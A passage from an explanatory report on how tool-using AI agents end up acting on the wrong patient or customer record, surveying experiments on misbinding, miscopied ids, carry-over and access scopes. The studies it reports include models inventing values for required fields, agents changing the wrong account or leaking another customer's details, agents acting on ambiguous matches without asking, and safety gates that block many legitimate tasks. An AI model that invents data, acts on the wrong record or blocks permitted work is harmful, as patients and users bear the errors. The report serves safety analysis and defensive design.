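Swapping one set of labels made the model give each person the other's city. When both sets were swapped, the labels matched again and the model's answers were correct. Random changes to the activations left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the errors came from swapping the labels. A model can therefore encode every name and number correctly and still pair them wrongly.

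Two pairs make a very short list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 entries, with nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and ten kinds of list. They found that models look up an entry in three ways at once. For Joe's number, these would work as follows:

- The positional mechanism registers that Joe is in the second entry and takes the number from the second entry.
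- The lexical mechanism takes the number from the entry that contains "Joe".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to 50342.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the list puts the numbers first, as in "50342 Joe". These models process text from left to right, so they reach the number before the name and can't mark the number as Joe's. But when they reach the name, they can attach to it a pointer back to the number. Replies from record systems often have this order. In Maria's case, the search reply gave the `id` before the `name`.

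Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the mechanisms by running a model on two lists and moving its activations from one run to the other. Their lists paired things like people and drinks, but the method is easy to follow with patients. In the first run, the model gets the list above and a question about Tim's number. In the second run, the list is Joe 50117, Ann 50468, Pete 50342, Tim 50923, and the question is about Ann's number. Just before the model retrieves its answer in the first run, the researchers replace its activations at the last token with those from the second run. The number it then writes shows which mechanism was in control:

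| Mechanism in control | What the moved activations encode | Number written in the first run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | The second entry | 50342 |
| Lexical | Ann | 50117 |
| Reflexive | A pointer to 50468 | 50468 |
| None of them | Nothing that affects the answer | 50923 |

In lists of 20, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Its signal there was blurred, and the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted tended to come from entries close to the one it pointed to. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed sharp. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put all of this into a formula for the score of each entry i:

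Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each w is a weight. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest around the middle of the list. For a small Gemma model, the formula matched the actual answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every entry as equally likely.

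Without intervention, the mechanisms normally point to the same entry, their scores add up, and the model answers correctly. Errors should become more likely when the sharp signals weaken. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the entries, the lexical mechanism had less effect, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. A list with a page of notes under each patient is therefore probably riskier than a compact table, and any wrong number the model writes would tend to belong to a patient listed nearby.

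These experiments explain how misbinding can happen but don't measure how often it does, because researchers produced the wrong answers by altering activations in models that are now old. No two entries in a list shared a name, so the results don't show how the lexical mechanism handles two women named Maria Gonzalez.

Newer models seem to look up entries in a clean list very reliably. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave three models tables that paired words with numbers and asked for one entry, a task close to finding a patient's number by name. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered correctly at every table size tested, from 50 entries to 1,000.

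The evidence from agents is similar. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, models that acted directly never chose the wrong target when only one candidate fitted the request, or even when several records were near-duplicates. They chose wrongly mainly when the request was ambiguous or the right target depended on a date. Choosing badly between candidates is a different fault from confusing two entries that the request clearly distinguishes. Binding is the best understood cause, but it may well be a minor one in current agents.

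### Copying the number into the call

A language model can find the right number and still write it incorrectly. It generates the number again token by token, which doesn't guarantee an exact copy, whereas ordinary software would pass along the stored value.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model usually copies text. The model matches what it has copied so far to an earlier place in the text, then writes whatever came next there. Suppose it processes 48213 as two tokens, "482" and "13". After writing "482", it finds the earlier "482" and continues with "13". But if the text also contains 48231, "482" has two possible continuations, and the model needs other information, such as the name beside each number, to choose between them.

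Guo and colleagues found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly, but often stopped too early or carried on too long when copying long runs of a single letter, where every position looks the same. The researchers did not test similar ids.

Dai and Fan found the same problem in tool calls. They gave two models a long sequence of identical items and a tool called `record_sequence`, and required each model to call it with an exact copy. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied correctly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Past those lengths, Gemini left out blocks of items and Claude duplicated them, with no sign in the call that anything was wrong. Dai and Fan note that a tool could avoid the problem by accepting a reference to the stored data instead of a copy.

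Models also make mistakes when copying long lists of varied data. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models reliably copied 100 high-precision numbers into Python code, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake. A number counted as wrong even if the model changed only its format.

An agent that renews one prescription has a much easier task, because it copies a single short number whose digits are mostly different. These results suggest that it will very rarely miscopy it.

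Some record systems use longer ids, such as UUIDs, which are random strings of 36 characters. Hale reports in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* that one UUID takes 24 tokens and a three-digit number takes one. Hale had Claude Haiku sort 200 items into 100 groups, each with its own id, and counted misspelled ids, missing ids and wrong totals. The model made 29 and 68 errors in two runs with UUIDs, and 7 and 5 with integers. When software replaced each UUID with an integer in the model's input and restored the UUID in its output, the model made 5 and 6 errors. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, scored 80% with UUIDs and 100% with integers.

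This test comes closest to an agent handling realistic ids, but it is small, the models are old, and it comes from a company whose product helps developers structure model output. The difference also disappeared when Hale halved the task; every kind of id then had 2 to 4 errors. The published totals combine misspelled ids with wrong counts, so the rate of miscopying can't be worked out from them.

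Replacing UUIDs with integers also has a drawback that Hale doesn't discuss. A misspelled UUID will almost certainly match no patient, so the server can reject it. But if the software has numbered the patients in a batch from 1 to 100, a model that writes 47 instead of 74 has identified another real patient, and the software will convert 47 into that patient's UUID. A clinic that makes this change would have fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors could reach the wrong patient's record.

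### Making up a value for a required field

Sometimes the model has no id to copy. A renewal tool may require a `patient_id` when the conversation contains only a name. The agent should search for the id or ask for it, but the model can instead fill in a made-up value that looks like a patient id.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how strongly a required field pushes models towards this. One set of prompts described a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but did not include the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the prompt. Usman asked for the answer in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form with required fields and no such option. These are the percentages of responses with invented content for five of the thirteen models:

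| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always stated in prose that it had no information, but it invented a reaction every time the form required one. Ten of the thirteen models invented content in every trial with required fields. Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the form, which is honest but leaves the receiving software with a reply it can't use. Usman also tested six models with an explicit instruction not to infer people's reactions, and it made no difference to four of them.

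Usman then restricted the models' output to what the form permitted, as developers can with a tool's schema. Five smaller models invented content in nearly every trial, even when the permitted values included "insufficient evidence". They sometimes chose that value in a field about how controversial the post was, but never in the fields for the reaction itself. Usman suggests this happens because developers train models to treat following a format as a strict rule and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

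A model might not treat a patient number the same way. In another of Usman's tests, the prompt described a support call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 always invented a value for the customer's mood, which had a fixed set of choices. But in the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. An id is usually a text field, so a model might write a placeholder there too. The `Patient/UNKNOWN` placeholder that Moll and colleagues recorded fits this, as does another mistake in the same note, `Patient/` with no id after it.

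A developer who sees such placeholders may make the field accept only five digits. The model then can't write a placeholder, so it has to produce a number unless it refuses. If Usman's results apply here, this check could turn harmless failures into calls with real patients' ids. Nobody appears to have tested this.

How often a model invented information also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet invented reactions to the social media post in 90% of trials but never invented what the customer had said, so a clinic can't assume that a model that is careful with one kind of form will be careful with patient ids. The models Usman tested had no search tool, whereas an agent that can look up a missing id has an easy alternative to making one up.

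*CONFETTI* (2025) tested actual tool calls, checking for invented arguments in conversations that used more than 80 tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest validity rate, 72.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B had 62.7%. These models are now well out of date, and the scores cover arguments of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would invent a missing patient id.

An agent can also find itself without an identifier partway through a task, when a lookup fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents that state values their tools never returned. Its 1,024 test questions include requests for a patient's latest haemoglobin result, and the tool replies with one of eight kinds of faulty response, such as a success message with a corrupted value. In these questions, the user supplies the patient's number and the result is missing. An agent whose search for the patient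 fails has a similar problem, but the missing value determines whose record it will change.

### Carrying over an earlier patient

A nurse asks an agent for Ann's last three blood tests and then types, "Now renew Joe's inhaler." Ann's number is still in the conversation, in every earlier tool call and its result. The copying method that Guo and colleagues describe could carry it into the new call. When the model has written `"patient_id": "`, every earlier occurrence of that exact text is followed by Ann's number. Joe's name should outweigh this, and probably usually does, but no published experiment seems to have measured how often an agent uses the previous patient's id.

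There is evidence of similar carry-over in other conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 conversations with GPT-5.2 and found that the model relied too heavily on its own earlier replies in about 14% of turns. Another model classified the turns, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. In one case, the user moved a story to a new location and GPT-5.2 confused it with an earlier one. Confusing two patients would be the same sort of mistake, although an id in a tool call is much more precise than a detail in a story, and the 14% includes many other kinds of error.

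Long conversations create another risk because many agents replace the older parts with a summary. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tested whether models drop an early assumption after the user has corrected it, in writing, planning and coding tasks. The old assumption affected later answers more when the model worked from a summary than when it had the full conversation. One suggested reason is that a summary can leave out how certain something was. In Maria's case, a summary might read "Patient: Maria Gonzalez, 48231" and omit that the search had found two matches. Every later call would then use that number, with nothing in the summary to show it might be wrong. In the paper's tests, telling the model to consider several possibilities made the problem worse still, apparently because it listed them without ruling any out.

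An agent with long-term memory can also pick up a user's id from a different conversation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to a shared memory store. When the agent searched the store for one user, it got back another user's entries. The model may then accurately copy an id that was already wrong in the text it received. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) covers a closely related danger, in which an agent misuses one user's account on behalf of another because of how its memory records ownership.

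Researchers have studied batches less. An agent that processes 50 renewals in one prompt has 50 names and 50 numbers in its context, so it can match any name to the wrong number or copy any of them incorrectly. Hale's sorting task was a batch of this kind, but the results don't show whether any item ended up under another group's id.

### Finding the cause in a log

After a real failure, an investigator can first search for the wrong id in everything the model received before the call, including the instructions, the conversation, the tool results and any memory entries. If the id appears there, its location narrows down the cause. The investigator can then rerun the same model on the same text with only one thing changed.

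| Where the wrong id appears | Likely cause | What to change in the rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere, but it closely resembles the right id, which the model had received | Miscopying | Use ids that look very different from one another |
| Nowhere, and it resembles no id the model received | Invention | Supply the right id |
| Beside another name in the same list or search result | Misbinding | Reorder or shorten the list |
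| In an earlier task, a summary or a memory entry | Carry-over | Remove the earlier material |

If the error becomes much rarer after the change, the suspected cause is probably right. A model can give different answers to the same text, so the investigator needs many runs with the change and many without it.

A wrong id that closely resembles one in the text is fairly strong evidence of miscopying. Only 48 other five-digit numbers, again leaving out those that start with zero, differ from 48213 by one changed digit or one swap of neighbouring digits. A model that invented a five-digit number at random would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of producing one of them. Models don't invent numbers at random, though, and a coincidence is more likely if the text contains dozens of ids.

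When the id appears beside another person's name, that person's record needs checking against the request. If it also fits, the agent may have chosen poorly between two matches rather than paired a name with the wrong id.

Maria's case shows why the investigator needs the model's full input. The swapped digits in 48213 and 48231 look like a copying error, but the application never gave the model 48213, so the model could not have miscopied it. Someone who had only the portal's session and the server's log might spend weeks investigating a copying error that never happened.

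The model's written reasoning, if the clinic has stored it, is less reliable evidence of why it chose a patient than a rerun with one thing changed. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some traces, the model gave an answer first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. An agent's stated reason for choosing a patient could be just as misleading.

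## How often agents act on the wrong person

Three experiments have measured this error, all using cases that researchers deliberately made confusing. They added a second customer with the same name, wrote requests that fitted several people or files, or altered a patient's record number. The reported rates measure how often agents make the error in such cases. Nobody appears to have published data on how often these cases arise in a clinic.

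### One matching record or two

Under Zhao and colleagues' look-or-ask standard, an agent should look up a fact before acting if a read-only call can settle it, and otherwise ask the user. If the search tool returns only the first match, the agent has to ask every time, even when only one patient has the name.

The standard applies no matter how unlikely it is that another patient has the same name. Under most other rules about when to ask, the agent weighs the chance of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking. A clinic might reasonably allow that for an appointment reminder but not for a warfarin prescription.

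Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 short requests in 14 settings, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva," to find out how much the search tool matters. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record by its id, and a tool for the requested action, whose description included a warning that the action was permanent. The system prompt contained only the agent's role. In some runs one record matched the request, and in others two matched equally well. Each agent ran 80 times under each condition. The researchers tested 36 older models and, separately, the three newest Claude and GPT models they could get in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

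| Records that fit | What the search returned | Older models acted | Newest models acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | That record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

A count and a full list both show the agent that two records fit, but the list stopped many more of the older models from acting. Individual models varied widely around these averages. With both records listed, Llama 4 Maverick still acted in 98% of runs. Mistral Large 3 never acted when given a count or a list, but it also acted in only 8% of runs when a single record fit, so it avoided mistakes by asking about almost everything.

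The older models had mostly detected how many records matched. In a separate test, most gave the correct number. Several models also mentioned the number in their reasoning in at least 85% of the runs in which they went on to act.

Across the 36 older models, agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened the second record and in 74% of the rest. The agents chose whether to open it, so this could just mean that cautious agents both look more and act less. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. When only one record fitted, it still acted almost every time.

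Longer requests made older models more likely to act despite ambiguity. In one version, the user asked for an action on a name that matched one record, then for the same action on a name that matched two. The search listed both matches, yet 29 of the 36 models acted on the ambiguous part in at least a third of runs. When they acted, they usually acted on both matches. A nurse who typed "Renew Joe's inhaler, and also Maria Gonzalez's warfarin" might get a warfarin order for each of the clinic's two patients named Maria Gonzalez.

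If someone can undo an action, the standard also lets an agent act first and tell the user afterwards, but this worked badly. Thirteen older models acted more often in a version where they could undo the action, but of the 12 that acted after a count, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

The 54% measures how often agents guessed, not how often they acted on the wrong record, because nothing in the test identified which of the two records the user meant. If each was equally likely, about half the guesses would have been wrong.

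The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction for when several records fit: "do not choose for them; tell them what you found and ask". With a count of two, the instruction cut the older models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. However, 16 of the 36 then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record fitted. Only seven still acted on a single match and mostly stopped when there were two.

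### A second customer with the same name

The retail test is closer to Maria's case because it has both a right account and a wrong one. It uses tau-bench, an established benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop and another language model plays the customer. The shop's lookup tool takes a name and postcode and returns the first customer who matches. This weakness cannot show up with the original data because no two of its 500 customers share both a name and a postcode.

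Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to 87 of the tasks, with the same name and postcode as the first but a different street, email address and order history. Thirteen older models ran every task, which gave 1,131 conversations for each version of the test.

When the lookup returned the second customer, the agents changed that person's account in 23% of conversations. This rose to 26% in a version where the simulated customer could give a street address if asked. In most of these conversations, the agent had sent no message questioning whether it had the right account. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of its 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 7 of its 40, for a total of 18 out of 80.

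These rates may understate the danger for prescriptions. The second customer's account contained none of the orders that the person chatting asked about, so an agent told to cancel an order often had nothing there to cancel. But a new prescription doesn't need an existing entry, so Maria's agent could add the warfarin prescription to any record it opened.

An agent can reveal someone else's information even if it makes no wrong change. A message counted as a leak if it gave the person chatting a detail found only in the other customer's records, such as an email address, an order number or a full street address. When the other customer was returned first, agents leaked information in 92% of conversations.

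Zhao and colleagues then compared the shop's original lookup with three replacements:

- The full list returns the id of every matching customer.
- The masked list also returns every id, with part of each street address hidden, as in "7** Park Avenue".
- The street check returns an error if several customers match, and asks for a street address. It gives out an id only when the street matches exactly one customer, and it performs this comparison on the server, so the agent never receives the other customer's details.

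The results below are for simulated customers who knew their street. For the first three lookups, the results average the runs in which the second customer came first and those in which that customer came second.

| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Other customer's details leaked | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
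| Full list | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked list | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| No second customer | – | – | – | 66.0% |

All the wrong changes in the first row came from the half of the runs in which the second customer was listed first. In the other half, the agents completed 65% of tasks.

A full list prevents most wrong changes, but it shows the agent two profiles, and agents often repeated details from them. With the masked list, agents tended to read out the choices and ask which street was right. In a clinic, Maria would learn from this question that another Maria Gonzalez is a patient there and lives on Elm Street. Some models usually avoided this. Claude Opus 5.5 named the other street in 1 of 37 conversations, while GPT-6.1 sol named it in 31.

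Even with the full list, the models made some wrong changes after asking the user a question. In the version where the customer could not give a street, the older models made 86 wrong changes with the full list, 67 of them after a message that raised doubt about the account. In 36 of those 67, the simulated customer had confirmed the agent's choice. If an agent asks Maria whether an email address is hers, a hurried yes adds very little evidence. Asking for her date of birth is better, because she has to know it and the other patient's is probably different.

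The street check performed best, but its zeros for wrong changes and leaks are partly due to the test setup, since a truthful customer who knows the right street can reach only the right account. The completion rate is more informative, and it stayed at 66.5%, about the same as with one customer. The researchers did not test customers who lied about their street or didn't know it. Anyone who knows Maria's address could pass the check, so it does not replace signing in. If a father and son had the same name and address, both would match and the tool would return an error, which is much better for a prescription than a guess.

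### When the lookup hides the second record

With the original lookup, the newest models did barely better than the older ones. The earlier proof that an agent can't ask selectively with such a lookup explains why more intelligence doesn't help. Imagine two clinics that are identical except that one has a second Maria Gonzalez, and nothing the agent is permitted to read reveals her. The agent starts with the same prompt and request at both clinics, and any search it runs gets the same reply. Until it asks a question or acts, it therefore has the same chance of taking any given step at both, so its chance of acting without asking is also the same.

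Zhao and colleagues extend the proof to searches that differ slightly between the two clinics. Let α₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking when one record matches, and α₂ the probability when two match. Let ε measure how well anyone could tell the two situations apart from what the agent has read, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly. (Formally, ε is the largest difference in probability that the two situations give to any set of transcripts.) Then

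|α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε

ε is 0 when the search hides the second record completely. If the search returns a count of matches, ε is large, so a careful agent can behave differently.

The same limit applies to any safeguard that has only the information available to the agent, including a warning in the prompt or a second model that reviews the call. When the search returned only the first match, the prompt instruction described above made 23 of the 36 older models at least 20 points less likely to act on a single matching record. But no model's rate with two records differed from its rate with one by more than 9 points. In the shop test, gpt-oss-120b changed the wrong account in 20 of 87 conversations at low reasoning effort and still did so in 17 at high effort.

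Agents can still use such a lookup safely if they ask every user for identifying information, but how many legitimate requests they then fail to complete depends on what they ask for. Zhao and colleagues added a warning to the lookup's result that other customers might match, and a rule that the agent must then get information that singles out one account, such as an email address. With these additions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol avoided changing wrong accounts only because they stopped changing any accounts. When there was no second customer, completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80. The simulated customers had no email address to give. Patients usually know their date of birth, so a clinic that asked all of them for it would probably lose few renewals.

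### A gate that waits for a clear winner

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* tested a safeguard that works after the search, when the agent has candidates to compare. Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Five models ran each task with six methods, for 1,800 runs. Four methods required the agent to choose a tool and a target, and differed in which tools and candidate records the agent saw. The other two put a gate before the action and let the agent decline to act or ask a question.

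The gate first lists the people or things the tool needs and collects every plausible candidate for each. It then applies the threshold and margin rule described earlier. With a minimum score of 0.8 and a minimum lead of 0.2, scores of 0.95 and 0.40 pass. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 fail because the lead is too small, and scores of 0.60 and 0.10 fail because the best score is too low. When the gate blocks a call, the agent asks the user a question, such as which of two named colleagues they mean. One version also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice.

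| Method | Wrong tool | Wrong target | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four methods without a gate | 0% | 24.0% to 26.0% | 74.0% to 75.0% |
| Gate | 0% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 0% | 0% | 26.0% |

Without a gate, showing the agent a list of candidates left the wrong-target rate unchanged at 26.0%. Of 300 runs, the simplest method without a gate got 222 right and 78 wrong, and the gate got 95 right and none wrong. The gate therefore prevented at least 127 correct actions along with the 78 wrong ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they checked this only on tasks they had labelled unambiguous. The gate also stopped the agent from acting on many tasks that every other method got right.

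Each run ended when the agent asked its question, so a blocked task could not succeed. In the shop test, where a simulated customer supplied a street, asking barely reduced task completion. If a user answered the questions, agents with the gate would probably complete far more than 32% of tasks, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

The wrong-target rate needs similar care. The published percentages work out to these counts for the simplest method:

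| Kind of task | Tasks | Wrong runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right target depended on a date or time | 8 | 40 of 40 |
| The request didn't identify one target | 5 | 25 of 25 |
| People or things shared a name, or a name appeared in several systems | 13 | 13 of 65 |
| All others | 34 | 0 of 170 |

The first two kinds make up 13 of the 60 tasks and 65 of the 78 errors. In the five tasks with no identifiable target, any action counted as wrong and the agent was not allowed to ask, so failure was almost guaranteed. In the eight date tasks, agents typically moved an internal meeting about a product launch when the user meant the launch event. All five models failed every run of these tasks despite their very different strengths, so the wording of the tasks or the answer key may be partly to blame. Without these two kinds, the error rate falls from 26% to about 6%.

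The tasks with shared names matter most for a clinic, and their error rate was 20% without a gate. That rate is worrying, but the sample was small. The tests with similar customer accounts, which one might expect to resemble patient records, produced no errors. None of the 60 tasks involved medical records.

### Altered patient records

The third experiment did use medical data. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues (2025) built a record system from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of real hospital records. Each agent received records of ten emergency visits by the same patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. It could write "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain.

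In one batch, all ten visits matched. In each of three others, the researchers had altered one visit by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" for a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never flagged either of the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, flagged 4.4% of swapped headers and less than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it left out an answer in 12.6% of cases. The other models rarely did either. The study's abstract doesn't give the rate of "UNKNOWN" or skipped answers when nothing was wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the 17.4% was a response to the swap.

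The swapped header is the most serious failure because it would have carried another patient's diagnoses, and an agent that copied them put them on the wrong person's record. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* warns that the same kind of error could send a stroke protocol to the wrong patient.

Whether the agents should have noticed depends on what the researchers told them to do. The abstract describes the job as copying codes, with an option to abstain, and mentions no instruction to check that all ten visits belonged to the same person. An agent could easily have taken "uncertain" to mean uncertain about the code, and the codes were there to read. The age change is also a doubtful test, because a patient's age changes over several years of hospital visits. A shift would look suspicious only if it didn't fit the dates.

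A changed digit is a fairer test because the agent could see that nine visits had one number and the tenth had another. A tired clerk might miss the difference too, but a few lines of ordinary software would catch it every time.

If nobody told the agents to check identity, the results are weak evidence of whether they could have, but they suggest that a hospital can't count on an agent to check unprompted, at least with these models. That fits the count test, in which older models could report that two records matched but acted anyway. All the models Klang and colleagues name date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. The newest models in the count test looked for the second record without being told to, so they might well do better here.

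### From a test to a clinic

None of these percentages is an error rate for live care. To estimate one from the shop test's result, a clinic would need to know how often a patient's search details also match someone else's, and how often its lookup doesn't show that there is more than one match.

Suppose 1 request in 500 comes from a patient with a namesake in the same postcode, and the clinic's lookup returns only the first match. That match is the wrong patient half the time. Suppose the agent then writes to the wrong record in a quarter of those cases, as in the shop. This gives 1/500 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 wrong order in 4,000 requests. A clinic that handled 200 requests a day would make about one wrong order every 20 days. Apart from the quarter, these figures are invented, and a clinic with many families who share surnames and first names could have a much higher rate.

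Few real tools seem to be as bad as the shop's. In their survey of 418 lookup tools, Zhao and colleagues found only four that clearly returned just the first of several matching records, and three of those belonged to benchmarks. They chose the software by hand, so the survey doesn't establish how common such tools are in hospitals. The three experiments also leave out some ways of naming the wrong person, such as when a daughter signs in to her own account and asks about her father.

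### What clinical benchmarks measure

The main benchmarks that test agents on medical records don't report how often agents act on the wrong patient, and some are built so that this error can hardly occur.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets 300 tasks on a FHIR server with the records of 100 patients. An agent could in principle act on the wrong patient, though most tasks give the patient's record number, and the task that asks the agent to find a number supplies both name and date of birth. The record numbers are also unusually safe because each is the letter S followed by seven random digits, which allows ten million numbers for 100 patients. If an agent garbled one at random, the chance of matching another patient's number would be about 1 in 100,000, but it could be close to certain at a clinic that numbers its patients in sequence.

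When an agent in MedAgentBench tries to write to a record, the test never carries out the request. Software checks the contents against a set of rules and tells the agent that the write succeeded. An order for the wrong patient should fail those rules, but it would be counted as a failed task, just like a wrong dose or a badly formed request. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of tasks. The published success rates don't show whether any of the remaining 30% involved the wrong patient.

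*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations and take an average of 27 tool calls. The agent's orders change the record, and graders inspect the result. But each task runs on its own server, which holds only one patient's record, so there is no other patient to confuse with the right one. The instructions also give the patient's identifier. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks, the best result of the 12 models. The researchers sorted the failures into data retrieval, clinical reasoning, carrying out actions and documentation, with no category for acting on the wrong patient.

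Scale AI's *clinicare bench* uses the records of 364,627 patients, but its main tools open only one patient's chart at a time. FHIR-AgentBench includes the patient's number in the question.

Limiting an agent to one patient is a sensible way to test medical judgement, because a wrong treatment plan is easier to interpret if the agent was certainly reading the right chart. It is also good practice in a real system. But a hospital would be wrong to treat a high score on such a benchmark as evidence that an agent can safely use an account that opens every chart.

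A benchmark could measure the error without much extra work. It would need several patients who share names and postcodes, requests that don't include a record number, and a simulated patient who can answer a question about their date of birth. Zhao and colleagues recommend varying what the lookup shows and reporting wrong changes, leaks and completed tasks together. One measure alone can mislead, because an agent that refuses every request makes no wrong changes, and one that reads out everyone's address may complete most of its tasks. For MedAgentBench, a first step would not need new runs. Jiang and colleagues saved each finished conversation for grading, so someone could count how many attempted orders in those files named a patient other than the one in the task.

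## Why a privileged service account lets the error through

A wrong patient number harms nobody until a server acts on it. The server at Maria's clinic accepted 48231, and it would do the same at any clinic where four things are true:

1. The server authorizes the credential that arrives with a request.
2. That credential covers every patient.
3. The model supplies the patient identifier.
4. Nothing compares that identifier with the signed-in person.

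The server will therefore accept any existing patient's identifier, provided the request is well formed and no clinical rule, such as a check for duplicate drugs, blocks it. The clinic could have stopped Maria's order by making any one of the four premises false.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, express the weakness as a formula. They work on software that many hotels share. Let E(p) be the set of hotels whose data the holder of credential p may see. When a request from p names hotel t, a conventional server grants it if t ∈ E(p). An agent that holds p and chooses t can therefore reach

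Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

which is all the data of every hotel in the set. For a clinic's service account, E(p) contains every patient, so the test t ∈ E(p) is true of anyone with a record. It rejects a made-up number such as 90000 and nothing else. In effect, the permission check has become a second check that the patient exists.

### What a system-wide permission covers

FHIR servers commonly express permissions as short strings called scopes. The agent at Maria's clinic would need `system/Patient.rs` to read and search patient records, and `system/MedicationRequest.c` to create medication orders. The word before the slash shows whose access the scope describes, the word after it gives the type of record, and the letters after the dot stand for create, read, update, delete and search.

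Neither a `patient/` scope nor a `system/` scope names a patient. HL7 describes these scopes as defining what a program may access, not whose records. For a `patient/` scope, the server sends a separate value with the credential to identify the one patient it covers. A `system/` scope needs no such value and covers every patient that the server's policy allows.

HL7 intends system scopes for cases with no user in the loop, such as an alert engine that watches all laboratory results. A patient portal agent has a user in every conversation, but the rules for obtaining the credential don't clearly exclude it. They also cover programs that people interact with, if those people don't authorize the access themselves and there is "no compelling need" for them to do so. A developer in a hurry could easily decide that the agent qualifies.

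HL7 recommends that these credentials expire after five minutes, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The short lifetime doesn't help Maria, because the agent needs only a moment to send her order, and the next credential covers every patient too.

A system scope can cover less than the whole clinic. Even `system/*.cruds`, which permits every action on every type of record, gives full access only within a policy that the server's operators set for that program. For example, the clinic could limit the agent to patients enrolled in the portal. This would put fewer people at risk, though both women called Maria Gonzalez might well be enrolled.

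### The wrong number and its effect

The account's privileges did not make the model treat 48231 as Maria's number. They determined what happened after it did. Suppose the agent had used a credential that allowed approved renewals on Maria's own record and nothing else:

| Credential covers | Agent writes 48213 | Agent writes 48231 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria's record only | The renewal succeeds | The server refuses the order |
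| Every patient | The renewal succeeds | Warfarin goes on the other woman's record |

A model that miscopies numbers would do so equally often with a privileged service account or a narrower credential. With the narrower credential, Maria would get an error message and phone the clinic. A clinic that narrows the agent's access should therefore still expect failed renewals. Buying a better model without narrowing access would reduce the number of errors, but each could do as much damage as before.

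The separation is less clear in Maria's case, because the service account's broad access also helped give the model the wrong number. Her agent found 48231 through a search, which could return that record only because the account could search every patient. HL7 allows a server to leave out results outside the program's permissions. A search limited to Maria's own record would have returned 48213 or nothing.

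### The compiler and the billing file

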